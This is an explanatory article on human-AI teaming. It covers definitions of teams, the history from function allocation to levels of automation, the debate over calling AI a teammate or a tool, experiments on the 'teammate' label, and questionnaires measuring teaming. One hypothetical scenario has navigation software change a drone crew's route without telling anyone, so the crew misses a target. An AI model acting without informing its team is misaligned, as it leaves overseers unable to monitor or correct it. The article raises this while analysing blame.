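# Human-AI teaming: what treating AI as a teammate explains and what it leaves out

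## What is human-AI teaming, and where did the idea come from?

Human-AI teaming is an approach to research and design that treats an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a member of a team. The system has its own role and works towards the same goal as its human teammates, and they depend on each other's work. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study such teams in aviation, medicine, disaster response and cybersecurity, and very often in video games. Much of the older literature calls them human-autonomy teams or human-agent teams.

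These researchers have in mind teams like the drone crew described in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026). In this experiment, a crew of three carries out simulated reconnaissance missions. The pilot and the photographer are people, and the navigator is software. The navigator supplies the flight plan, with the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot flies the aircraft and negotiates an altitude with the photographer, who sets the camera, takes the picture and reports back to the other two. No crew member can get a usable photograph alone. Researchers have run many versions of this task with the software in different roles. In *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, it is the pilot. In some versions, a hidden experimenter played the software's part, so researchers could study a machine crewmate with fluent language before they had a program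 that could speak fluently.

Whether the navigator belongs to the team depends on what a team is. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the scientific academies that advise the US government, uses a definition from a 1995 review by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues, in which a team is two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. The report points out that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the soldier and the equipment are not a team. Nor are several people who report separately to a superior officer and receive separate orders. The drone crew meets the definition because it has one goal (good photographs), three distinct jobs, and a result that suffers if any one of the three members performs badly. The report also notes that the definition doesn't require every member to be human.

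Definitions of the human-AI team differ widely in how much they require. *Augmenting team cognition in human-automation teams* (Cuevas and colleagues, 2007), which used the term "automation", gives a short one. As the National Academies present it, the definition requires only one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much longer definition, based on a literature review. Hughes and Habli quote it in full. It describes a process between people and at least partly autonomous AI systems that act as team members, have unique and complementary capabilities, and work interdependently towards a common goal. Their roles adapt as they work. They coordinate, communicate in both directions and share their intentions, and they need shared awareness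 of the situation, shared mental models and trust.

The choice between these definitions determines which cases count as human-AI teaming. Suppose a model suggests labels for photographs and a person accepts or rejects each one. This fits the short definition fairly well but the long one badly, because it is hard to find adapting roles or a mutual sharing of intentions in it. Yet this is the most common set-up in the field, and 18 of the 54 experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed have roughly this form. By their count, 25 of the 54 would be excluded if researchers required an AI system that people perceive as a teammate and that brings capabilities the people lack.

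The long definition also mixes what makes a team with what makes a good one. A drone crew whose members distrust each other and misread each other's plans is a bad crew, but still a crew, and researchers will want to study it. A middle course that avoids this problem is to define a human-AI team as at least one person and at least one AI system working interdependently towards a common goal. Researchers can then measure how much trust and shared understanding a team has.

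### What the members need from one another

Interdependence is the degree to which one member's outcome depends on what the others do. Hughes and Habli borrow four forms of it from the psychology of human teams. In *pooled* interdependence, members contribute separately without interacting, as three drones would if each photographed a different valley. In *sequential* interdependence, one member must act before another can, as when the pilot cannot set a course until the navigator has sent a waypoint. In *reciprocal* interdependence, members go back and forth, as when the pilot and photographer exchange messages to settle on an altitude. In *intensive* interdependence, all the members deal with one problem at once. For example, if the aircraft overshoots a target and the photographer wants another pass, the pilot has to turn and the navigator has to rework the route. Hughes and Habli class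 the drone crew as intensive. They doubt that findings carry over easily from one form to another, so they object to treating everything published under the name "human-AI team" as evidence about the same thing.

People who depend on each other do better if they can anticipate each other. A mental model is a team member's organised picture of the task, its current state and where it is heading. A shared mental model is the part of that knowledge that members have in common and that lets them predict one another's needs and actions. A pilot who knows that the photographer needs a steady altitude over the target will finish climbing before the aircraft gets there, without being asked. The navigation software needs some counterpart to this knowledge, such as an estimate of when the pilot will want the next waypoint. Without that estimate, the pilot must request every waypoint. The review *From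 testbeds to high-stakes work* lists shared mental models among the key factors in human-AI teaming because they help team members predict actions and keep work flowing smoothly.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment more than lasting knowledge. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual account, which comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and has three levels. The pilot reads the altimeter (perception), realises that the aircraft is too low for the photographer's camera setting (comprehension), and predicts that it will pass the target before it can climb (projection). *Shared* situation awareness covers only what several members need to know. The pilot and photographer both need to know the altitude, but only the photographer needs to know the shutter speed.

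When a crew includes software, the requirement applies to both the people and the software. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* applies it to combat pilots, who must understand the system's limits, current mode, next action and level of confidence. The system must also have a usable model of the pilot's intentions, attention and workload. More disclosure is not always better, because a machine that reports everything creates more work for the person reading it.

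Researchers disagree about where a team's understanding resides. Those in the mental-model tradition look for it in the overlapping knowledge of individual members, while proponents of interactive team cognition locate it in the members' communication and coordination. The second view has a practical advantage for studying teams of humans and AI, because a researcher can log who told whom what, and when, without first deciding whether a navigation program understands anything.

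The last distinction is between taskwork, the knowledge and skill that a member's own job requires, and teamwork, which lets the members act together. The navigator does taskwork when computing a route that avoids hazards, and teamwork when sending the pilot the next waypoint in time to use it. The photographer's taskwork includes choosing the focus and shutter speed, while telling the others that the picture is good, so that they can move on, is teamwork. A navigator could therefore be excellent at planning routes but a poor member of the crew. This distinction is also why the National Academies committee holds that adding up the members' individual performances does not give the team's performance.

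### How machines came to be called teammates

Engineers described the relationship between people and machines in several other ways before they called it a team, each time in response to a practical problem of the period.

At first, the difficulty was deciding what to automate. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better and what machines do better, so that designers could assign each task accordingly. Specialists call this function allocation. For the drone crew, a designer using this method would probably give route calculation to the machine and judging a photograph to the person. The method provides little guidance on when the route should arrive or what the pilot should do if it looks wrong.

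By the 1970s machines could run whole processes by themselves for long stretches, and designers had to work out what was left for the person to do. Their answer was supervisory control, which Thomas Sheridan and Gunnar Johannsen described in 1976. The human sets the overall goals, monitors whether operations are proceeding as desired, and intervenes when they are not. Sheridan's 1978 work with William Verplank is usually cited for the related idea of levels of automation. The National Academies committee notes that the phrase "supervisory control" came from earlier studies of human workplaces, where Roethlisberger and Dickson used it in 1934 for the division of functions among workers in a production team. Nobody took the phrase to imply that supervisor and supervised were equals.

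A fixed division of labour between people and machines works poorly when conditions change during the work. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues list several approaches that made it more flexible, including adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction, in which either side can take the lead. They link all of these to the hope that machines will come to work "less like tools and more like teammates".

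In military aviation, meanwhile, that hope had taken the form of an "electronic crew member", which researchers discussed in the 1990s. Fighter pilots had to manage more sensors, threats and aircraft systems than one person could easily attend to, and the electronic crew member would share the load as a second person in the cockpit might. The National Academies committee cites Taylor and Reising's 1995 work to show how old the idea of AI as a teammate is. It also cites them for the view that the human should stay in charge, so the idea included human authority from early on.

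The "team player" papers of the following decade began from accidents and breakdowns, which investigators tended to blame on "human error". In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued instead that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. They wanted designers to build in two properties from the beginning: *observability*, which lets users see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and *directability*, which lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in. In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a team player.

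The 2022 National Academies report applied the idea to military command, where AI recommendations may feed into decisions about the use of force across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Its concern was that people might lose control of fast, complicated systems. The report noted the common assumption that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI systems working alone, and judged that this will happen only if people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in good time. It conceded that AI at the time fell well short of a good teammate, but defended the metaphor as a target for design.

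Work psychologists had a different motive. Berretta and colleagues, concerned about the quality of jobs, argue that treating AI as a team member directs attention to employees' needs and can leave people with the creative work they identify with while machines take over monotonous or safety-critical tasks.

Language models have changed the problem again. An agent built on one can plan a job in several steps, hold a long conversation, explain what it is doing and revise its own work. By 2026 companies were placing these agents in the chat channels where their staff coordinate, so these office teams, like the drone crew, worked through text messages. Lou and colleagues see two obstacles to using the agents well. People often cannot state their goals clearly enough for an agent to follow, and many still treat agents as static tools, which leaves much of what the agents can do unused.

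That second complaint reverses the 2002 argument of Christoffersen and Woods, who found that machines fell short as teammates and told designers to change them. Lou and colleagues partly blame people, whose "behavioral resistance and inertia" keep them from accepting AI as a genuine member of the team. They come close to assuming that machines already meet the standard Christoffersen and Woods set.

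### What the framing selects and what it assumes

Calling the navigator a teammate, rather than a tool or a supervised machine, is a choice of framing. Hughes and Habli remark that one could, with some generosity, find team qualities such as interdependence in a car, an automatic light or a calculator, and they ask whether doing so helps. That is a sensible way to judge a framing, because it affects what designers build, what researchers measure and what everyone counts as a failure.

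In design, an engineer who thinks of the navigator as a tool will work on the accuracy of its routes, while one who thinks of it as a crew member will also work on what it reports to the pilot, how early it does so, and how the pilot can overrule it.

Treating AI as a teammate also changes what is measured, and the National Academies committee proposed two such measures. The first is the time an AI system takes to resolve uncertainty about the situation, its own role or the plan, divided by the time available for the decision. If the navigator needs 40 seconds to settle on a new route and the aircraft reaches the turning point in 50, the ratio is 0.8. The committee wants it much lower than 1, since the others need time to act on the answer. The second is an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which the system falls short of what people expected of it. If the navigator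 falls short of the crew's expectations in 12 situations out of 100, the rate is 0.12. Its makers can lower the rate by improving the software or by promising less. Both measures depend on what other team members need or expect, so they wouldn't mean much for a route planner judged in isolation.

How the navigation software is classified probably matters most for blame. Suppose it changes the route without telling anyone and the crew misses a target. If the software is a tool, the pilot should have checked the display. If it is a supervised machine, the pilot failed to monitor it properly. If it is a crew member, it failed to communicate, and the software needs fixing as well as the pilot's training.

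Researchers who use this framing also make three working assumptions, which they seldom state. Hughes and Habli's review is a good place to look for them because it covers only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it includes only researchers who chose the label.

One assumption is that the team is a bounded group with known members. The reviewed experiments usually paired one person with one AI system. The largest team had nine members, and no team had a leader outside it. For the drone crew, this assumption places in the background the commander who ordered the mission, the firm that updates the navigation software and the other crews that fly with the same software.

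The members are also supposed to share a goal. Hughes and Habli sorted the work in each experiment into seven types, one of which is negotiation between parties in conflict. They found no negotiation, because no experiment deliberately gave people and AI systems opposing views. The pilot and the photographer do bargain over altitude, but they are working out how to get a picture they both want.

Finally, researchers measure success by how well the group does its own task. The most frequent goals in the review were winning a game and classifying objects correctly. Drone crews in this line of research are scored on good photographs, missed targets and time spent in alarm states. The score doesn't change if the photographer slowly loses the ability to judge a picture unaided, or if the photographs harm someone on the ground.

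## Can an AI system be a teammate, or only a tool?

Most people who study human-AI teams accept that software can be a member of one. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, many people hold the opposing view, that AI systems are tools and researchers should call them tools, but they remain a minority. Some of them object to what the word "teammate" leads users and designers to do. Others think machines aren't teammates, because machines lack something that every teammate must have.

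### The case against

The practical objection to calling AI a teammate comes mainly from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. People who hear that the drone crew's navigator is a teammate will expect it to behave like one, for instance by noticing that the pilot is overloaded and holding back a minor message, but designers may be unable to build that. In a 2021 passage quoted in the National Academies report, Shneiderman asks whether users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed".

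Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor distracts designers, leading them to imitate human abilities when they could use what computers do unusually well. A designer who thinks of the navigator as a teammate might spend months on how it converses and never think of displaying two hundred possible routes at once. Words like "collaborator" also, in Shneiderman's view, play down what people contribute, especially responsibility and creativity. Shneiderman prefers the names supertools (software that greatly extends what its user can do), tele-bots (machines that a person operates from a distance) and active appliances (devices that, like a dishwasher, carry out a chosen programme by themselves). These names make it clear that the machine serves the user's goals and that the user stays in control.

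Each of these claims could be right even if the others are wrong. The one about ability was stronger in 2021 than it is now. O'Donnell (2026) criticizes the language of teammates in the magazine article *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, but grants that agents have become measurably better at complicated tasks. The claim about designers describes a temptation, which a designer can resist while still using the word "teammate". Experimenters have begun to test the claim that the word changes what users expect.

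In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass raised a deeper objection, arguing that machines lack qualities human teammates assume in one another. A photographer, for example, assumes that the pilot wants to get home, gets tired, and would be ashamed to let the crew down. Much of the photographer's ability to predict and trust the pilot depends on such assumptions. Groom and Nass stressed that a machine has no "personal needs", so these assumptions don't hold for it.

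It is unclear how much this harms a team. Some of what people assume about each other helps them deal with problems that software doesn't cause, such as a navigator cutting a route short because they are hungry. But a human navigator aboard the aircraft also has a strong reason to check the route twice that a program lacks, because their own safety depends on it.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that calling something collaboration assumes the parties have similar status, or at least behave as if they did. The parties must be capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. The paper holds that an AI system fails this condition because its relationship to people is one of *heteronomy*: it may have considerable freedom over its means, but at least one human always chooses its ends. The navigation software can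 pick the route, for example, but a person decided that photographs were needed.

Whoever did decide may have different interests from the people who work with the system, so the argument is also political. An office worker's AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer, so Evans and colleagues describe AI in the workplace as "primarily an extension of capital, not of labor". If the employer wants the agent to record how long each task takes and the worker doesn't, the agent will record it. Evans and colleagues suggest that transparency and respect for human dignity may therefore require a sharp line between real peers and "faux" ones.

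The doubtful step is the inference that something isn't a collaborator if others set its goals. A human navigator doesn't choose the mission either. Evans and colleagues could reply that the navigator accepted the job, can protest or resign, and has interests that the commander must take into account. That seems a good reply, but the argument then depends on the person, unlike the program, having something at stake, which is very close to what Groom and Nass said.

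### The case for

The National Academies committee defends the word "teammate" by asking what any member of a team, human or not, must do, know and contribute. An AI system qualifies if it can work interdependently with the others and has some autonomy in its part of the work. The committee's main evidence that members needn't be human is that armed forces have long worked with birds and non-human mammals. It also describes the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where military and police personnel worked with search dogs and drones. The dogs did not have to search the way a person would, or with the same senses.

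This makes the committee's position more modest than the word "teammate" may suggest. The committee thinks a human-animal team is probably a better model for human-AI teams than an all-human team. It advises against giving AI systems human-like features because these mislead people, and it agrees with Shneiderman on this point. It also denies that team members must be equal in capability, responsibility or authority, so calling the navigator a teammate does not mean accepting that it may overrule the pilot.

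The dog analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks only people can be teammates, but a much weaker answer to Groom and Nass. A search dog has many personal needs. It gets hungry and tired, can be hurt in the rubble, and often wants to please its handler, who relies on all of this. The analogy shows that a teammate can lack language and human reasoning, but it leaves open whether a teammate can lack any stake in what happens.

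The committee draws a second lesson from animals. People work together partly by inferring what others believe and intend, an ability called theory of mind. The committee suggests that animals manage with a "theory of behaviour", a grasp of what their human partner does in a given context, and that software might too. But the National Academies report says researchers don't yet know the limits of such teammates, or whether models of human or human-animal teams suit human-AI teams at all. This is a large concession, because one of the report's reasons for keeping the metaphor is that designers could then draw on decades of research into teams.

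Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, concede more to the critics but still use the word "team". They accept that teams, as researchers have traditionally defined them, need shared understanding and common goals, and that available AI has no consciousness, intentions or inherent understanding of goals. They propose defining a human-AI team by its members' complementary contributions to a joint result, without requiring mutual understanding.

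Richter and Schwabe use the example of a brainstorming session. Participants contribute ideas anonymously and aim for wild ones, so a program can join in without anyone needing to know what it understands. When Schwabe's group built such a program, they had to match the tone and length of a typical human contribution, which, as far as they knew, nobody had studied. In related work by other researchers, people assisted by a brainstorming agent became free riders and contributed less than they would have in a traditional meeting. Richter and Schwabe see this as a reason to re-examine what motivates people in teams. It is weaker evidence that the agent was a teammate, because people also do less of the work themselves when they use a tool such as a calculator.

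Richter and Schwabe also disagree with the committee about design. They endorse the argument that it is often useful to go along with people's habit of attributing agency to computers, because people can use more of their ordinary social skills with a program that behaves more like a human. They add that this works best when the interaction is simple and little depends on it. The committee had good reason to be more cautious, because it was considering the use of force.

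### Four test cases

This table clarifies the disagreement by applying each side's criterion to particular examples. The committee itself excludes the soldier's map and includes the search dog. The other verdicts follow from the criteria as their proponents state them.

| Case | Interdependence and some autonomy | Complementary contribution | Similar status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper map | No | Yes, if taken literally | No |
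| Search dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spell checker | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Agent that files bugs unasked | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the committee's criterion separates the cases. A map and a soldier make highly complementary contributions, since the map supplies knowledge of the terrain that the soldier lacks and the soldier does the walking, but Richter and Schwabe would surely not call the map a teammate. They also speak of a dynamic exchange of information between the parties, which a map cannot take part in. If that requirement is what excludes the map, however, their criterion moves back towards interdependence. Evans and colleagues' criterion may instead be too strict, because it groups the dog with the map, which would seem strange to handlers who call their dogs partners.

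The spell checker is harder to classify than it looks. It has a little autonomy, because it works without being asked, and it improves the writer's text. But the dependence is almost entirely one way, since the checker works the same even if the writer ignores every red underline. A checker that learns the writer's vocabulary depends on the writer slightly more. Interdependence and autonomy both come in degrees, and the committee does not say how much of either a teammate needs.

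Suppose a software company runs an agent that reads each day's code changes and opens a report in the team's bug tracker whenever it finds a fault. Developers plan their mornings around these reports. The agent depends on their replies, because without them it would keep reporting faults they have already decided to leave alone. The developers and the agent are interdependent, and nobody picks the agent up or puts it down as one does a tool. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* notes that critics of the tool metaphor complain about the use cases its proponents choose. The choice matters because the tool view seems obvious for a spell checker but fits this agent less well.

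*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of proactive agents in workplaces, concludes that both words mislead. "Tool" implies that the organisation has nothing to rethink, and "teammate" implies that agent and human can be equal partners. The objection to "teammate" is open to the committee's reply that teammates need not be equals. Evans and colleagues' worry is harder to answer here. If a manager uses the agent's reports to count each developer's mistakes, the agent still passes the functional test, but the developers would be unwise to treat it as a colleague.

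### One word, three questions

Ten researchers presented the paper *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate* at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. It proposes dividing the dispute into separate questions. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where two of the researchers work, describes the paper's three perspectives. The *functional* perspective concerns what a system does and how independently it does it. The *experiential* perspective concerns how people perceive and behave towards the system. The *normative* perspective concerns what role the system should have, how much control people should keep, and who answers for its decisions.

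For the bug-filing agent, the functional answer is that it finds and reports faults without being asked. The experiential answer may differ between developers, since one thanks the agent and another mutes it. The normative questions include whether the agent may assign a fault to a named person, and who is responsible when it misses a fault. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if every developer felt that the agent was a colleague, it still could not bear legal responsibility for anything.

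On this analysis, much of the disagreement between the committee and Evans and colleagues disappears. The committee makes a functional claim and explicitly denies that it implies equal responsibility. Evans and colleagues deny that the machine has the moral standing of a peer, which the committee never asserted, so they can both be right about the same agent. Shneiderman's predictions about disappointed users concern how people experience the system, so evidence of interdependence would not refute them, nor would evidence of disappointment refute the committee.

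The three perspectives do not settle every dispute. How much interdependence a team member needs is still a functional question, as the spell checker example showed. Groom and Nass's objection also remains, because the perspectives do not show whether a team works worse when one member has nothing at stake. Whether a company should call its agent a teammate is a normative question, but a sensible manager would want to know how the word affects the people who hear it. The answers therefore depend on each other in practice, even if the questions can be separated in theory.

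*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) contains a good example of this entanglement. It describes a hypothetical system that predicts machine breakdowns and takes part in the maintenance team's meetings, where it justifies its warnings and joins the discussion of what to do about them. Staff would no longer have to share their experiences with the system as a separate task, and oversight of the system would turn into critical discussion with it. Whether such discussion is an acceptable substitute for supervision is a normative question. A team could easily adopt the arrangement without noticing that it had answered this question, because the change looks functional, as if the system had only gained some new tasks.

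*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* had earlier tried to escape the dispute by comparing AI to the sidekick of popular fiction, who both does work and helps others do theirs. The metaphor's proponents applied it to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it gave them design ideas they would not otherwise have had. It is unlikely to satisfy Shneiderman, who had already listed "sidekick" among the appealing images that may deceive users.

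### What the label does

*What's in a Name?*, published in the journal *Human Factors* in June 2026, is the fullest test of the word "teammate" itself. The researchers studied *mind perception*, the extent to which people attribute mental states to something. Its two parts are *agency* (planning, reasoning and setting goals) and *conscious experience* (feelings and sensations). The researchers suspected that calling an AI system a "teammate" leads people to attribute both to it, and that this in turn affects whether they accept it.

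The research began with a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each thought of one AI system and rated how far it was a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw it more as a teammate also tended to attribute more of a mind to it. Seeing it as a tool was less strongly linked to attributing a mind to it. A survey can't show which came first, and people may call a system a teammate because it already seems to have a mind.

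The next two experiments supplied the label first and then measured how people saw the team member. In one, 485 students read about a newcomer to their team, either a person or an AI system, introduced as a "teammate" or a "support". The label made no difference to how they saw the human newcomer. They rated the AI "teammate" 4.68 out of 7 for agency and the AI "support" 4.35, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their ratings of the AI's conscious experience hardly changed. In the other experiment, 505 students read about an AI system described as either a "teammate" or a "tool". With this sharper contrast, the "teammate" label raised their ratings of both agency and conscious experience.

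The "teammate" label had opposing effects on acceptance. Students who attributed more agency to the AI system rated it as more useful and easier to interact with, and were more willing to interact with it, so the label helped by increasing perceived agency. When the researchers held mind perception constant, however, the label lowered the same three ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a point. With the two effects working in opposite directions, a plain comparison of the labels showed no significant difference on two of the three measures. The negative effect did not appear consistently across the studies. The researchers suggest that "teammate" may also make people feel threatened or worried about their jobs.

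*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives that suggestion some indirect support. In four experiments, the researchers described AI systems to 2,702 participants as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience raised mind perception more than autonomy did, but autonomy raised the sense of threat more. If the word "teammate" suggests both qualities, it could attract and alarm the same reader. Nobody has shown that this happened to the students, who only read a short description of an AI system and never worked with one. Such first impressions may fade after a week of use.

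Mind perception matters for blame as well as acceptance. In an experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, some participants read about an AI called Tony, a "fun-loving guy" with situational awareness who played the guitar, while others read about "the AI" or "the algorithm". All then divided responsibility for a harmful outcome among several parties. The researchers conclude that people who perceive a mind in an AI system put more of the blame on it. Tony's description is a much stronger cue than the word "teammate", so the effect in an ordinary office could be far smaller.

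Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues tested whether presenting AI as an employee affects actual work. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, describes their experiment, which grew out of a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their organisation already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on an organisation chart or something similar. In the experiment, the managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. The documents were identical for every group, but one group read that an AI tool had produced them, another that an AI employee called Alex-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

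Across the 813 managers with usable responses, the label made no significant difference. An effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI employees. In that subgroup, those who thought they were checking Alex-3's work did about 16% worse than those who thought they were checking a tool's. They were also more likely to ask for someone else to review it and took less of the responsibility themselves.

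Public accounts have often left out this restriction. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers found 18% fewer errors under the "employee" framing, and O'Donnell repeats the figure, but neither mentions the subgroup. The subgroup was also small, with only about 60 managers in each condition if 23% of the 813 managers had AI agents on their charts.

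The wording reproduced in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) raises a further difficulty, because the groups differed in who had drafted the documents as well as in the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves to draft the documents. Managers in the AI-employee group read that Alex-3 had drafted them, had been on the team for six months, and appeared on the department's chart. Wiles's own explanation depends partly on this difference. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that Wiles would read through an email ChatGPT had drafted because it would go out under Wiles's own name. But delegation alone can't fully explain the result, because the human Alex had also drafted the documents and been there six months, and managers in the subgroup checked Alex's work no less accurately than the tool's.

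Shneiderman feared that the word would raise users' hopes and then disappoint them. These experiments suggest somewhat different effects. The word makes people attribute slightly more of a mind to the system, and managers in workplaces that already list AI on the organization chart may take less care over work they still have to approve.

### How researchers measure the feeling of being a team

In all these experiments, the researchers supply the label. Researchers have also studied how far people come to see a system as a teammate on their own. In 2018 Wynne and Lyons introduced the term *autonomous agent teammate-likeness* for the extent to which a person perceives the system as a "highly altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronized agentic teammate" rather than merely an instrument (quoted in the National Academies report). Lyons and colleagues later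 added that people are more willing to see a system this way if it seems to have agency, can communicate, and appears to share their intent.

Teammate-likeness describes how an observer perceives a system. Navigation software is not altruistic, so a pilot who rates it highly for altruism is making the kind of mistake Shneiderman warned about. A high score therefore can't show that a system functions as a teammate, or that anyone should treat it as one.

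*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires that focus more closely on a particular piece of work. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale asks about the partner's conduct during one task. Its questions are based on eight properties that earlier researchers had listed for a good partner in joint activity, such as making its intentions clear, knowing its own limits and accepting direction. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine questions, three each on the team as a whole, the respondent's support for the partner, and the partner's support for the respondent. People answer both on a scale from 1 to 6.

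Attig and colleagues tested whether the questionnaires could distinguish good partners from bad ones by having 94 students play Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints from their partner. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program called Piers, whose rules came from human play, and two with a program called Rainbow. Rainbow had learned the game by playing with Piers, and programs that learn with a single partner tend to play badly with others.

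How a partner played affected the students' sense of being a team far more than whether it was human. They rated human partners 4.1 on average for cooperativity, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4, so the gap between the two programs was more than three times the gap between Piers and a person. On questions about the team as a whole, where 0% means everyone completely disagreed and 100% means everyone completely agreed, the average answer was 73% for a human partner, 68% for Piers and 35% for Rainbow. The students learned what their partner had been before they filled in the questionnaires, so they knew Piers was a program when they rated it. They had also never talked with it, because the game allowed only preset hints.

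The researchers then used both questionnaires with 182 people who checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, of varying helpfulness. In both studies, the cooperativity questions scored at least 0.90 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how consistent the answers to a set of questions are, on which 0.7 is usually acceptable. Such high consistency suggests that the questions measure one thing. The teaming questions as a whole scored from 0.81 to 0.93, but the three about the respondent's own support for the partner scored only 0.37 to 0.50 in the card game and reached an acceptable level with just one version of the chatbot. These low scores are awkward for the theory behind the teaming scale, which holds that people feel part of a team only if they feel that they are contributing to it.

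In a third study, Attig and colleagues surveyed 133 electric-car drivers about the trip planner that chooses their charging stops. They asked the cooperativity questions but left out the teaming ones because they judged that the planner has too little agency for a sense of teaming to arise. They may well be right, but this is a claim about how drivers experience the planner, and asking the drivers the teaming questions could have tested it.

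## What roles and authority do AI teammates have?

Even if everyone agrees that the drone crew's navigator is a team member, the crew still has to decide which jobs the navigator does, what it may do without asking, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Engineers worked on these questions for decades before anyone studied human-AI teams, and they began by trying to divide the work.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

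In 1951, Paul Fitts and colleagues listed people as better at improvising, exercising judgment, recognising patterns and recalling relevant facts. They listed machines as better at working fast, applying precise force, repeating tasks and calculating. Engineers nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The lists go out of date as machines improve. Language models now recall far more facts than any person, so a designer who followed the 1951 list would wrongly assign recall to people.

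Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the two columns with a ten-level scale in their 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. For example, a pilot would choose every waypoint, and the software would only follow them. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the person.

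Small steps on this scale can matter a great deal. At level 5, the computer waits for approval, so if a pilot is distracted, the route doesn't change. At level 6, the computer announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, so a distracted pilot gets a new route that nobody has looked at.

The National Academies committee says people have misread the scale as implying a conflict between human and machine control. The committee finds it more useful to ask whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A person who may act only on an order has little autonomy over that action. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy to protect itself, even if people decide everything else about its mission.

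Lists and levels both suit a division of labour that designers settle in advance. Under dynamic allocation, tasks move between person and machine during the work. If the pilot is busy avoiding a storm, for example, the navigator might take over the altitude discussion with the photographer and hand it back afterwards. If the software decides when to switch, the pilot doesn't have to ask but may not notice the change. If the pilot decides, the pilot always knows who is doing what but has to make the decision while already busy. NASA researchers whose work the committee cites favour letting the person decide. One of their three principles for these teams is an interface through which the operator directs the allocation.

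Lou and colleagues describe a similar tension in teams that include language-model agents. Well-defined roles make it clear who does what, while fluid roles let a team adapt when circumstances change. They think teams need both, and that keeping roles fluid takes more thought and coordination from the human members when they work with agents.

### What automation does to the remaining work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the assumption behind function allocation, that a designer can hand a task to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Suppose software replaces a human navigator. Someone on the remaining crew now has to enter the targets, learn the software's modes and check its routes for errors. That person also gets less practice at plotting routes, and so may become worse at spotting a bad one. Dekker and Woods wanted designers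 to spend less time on who controls what and more on how people and machines will work together.

Defenders of levels of automation accept much of this. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already written in 2000 that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. They also made the scale finer by dividing a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and giving each stage its own level. The navigator could then collect terrain data entirely by itself but have no authority to change course. Designers would check each proposed combination of levels for its effects on the person's workload, awareness and skill. In 2008 the same three researchers answered Dekker and Woods, arguing that decades of experiments support concepts such as workload and situation awareness, which the critics had dismissed as folk psychology.

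The best evidence for the defenders is probably *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014), in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while the system worked. It also tended to reduce people's awareness of the situation and worsen performance when the automation failed, especially if the machine chose actions as well as analysing information. Levels of automation are therefore useful for prediction, but one of the effects they predict is the side effect that Dekker and Woods complained about.

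### Five types of team

Designers can give an AI system any of these levels of authority. To find out what roles researchers have given it, Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers on "human-AI teams" from before April 2025. They found 552 records and narrowed them to 57 papers with experimental designs. They then excluded four papers that had no AI in the experiment, which left 53 papers reporting 54 studies.

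Hughes coded the studies with a 2012 classification of human teams. Each member's role received one or more labels for the kind of work involved, such as managing others, advising others or solving a problem with a definite answer. Each team also received one label for each of four main characteristics:

- Interdependence could be pooled, sequential, reciprocal or intensive.
- Roles were *functional* if members could not swap jobs and *divisional* if they could.
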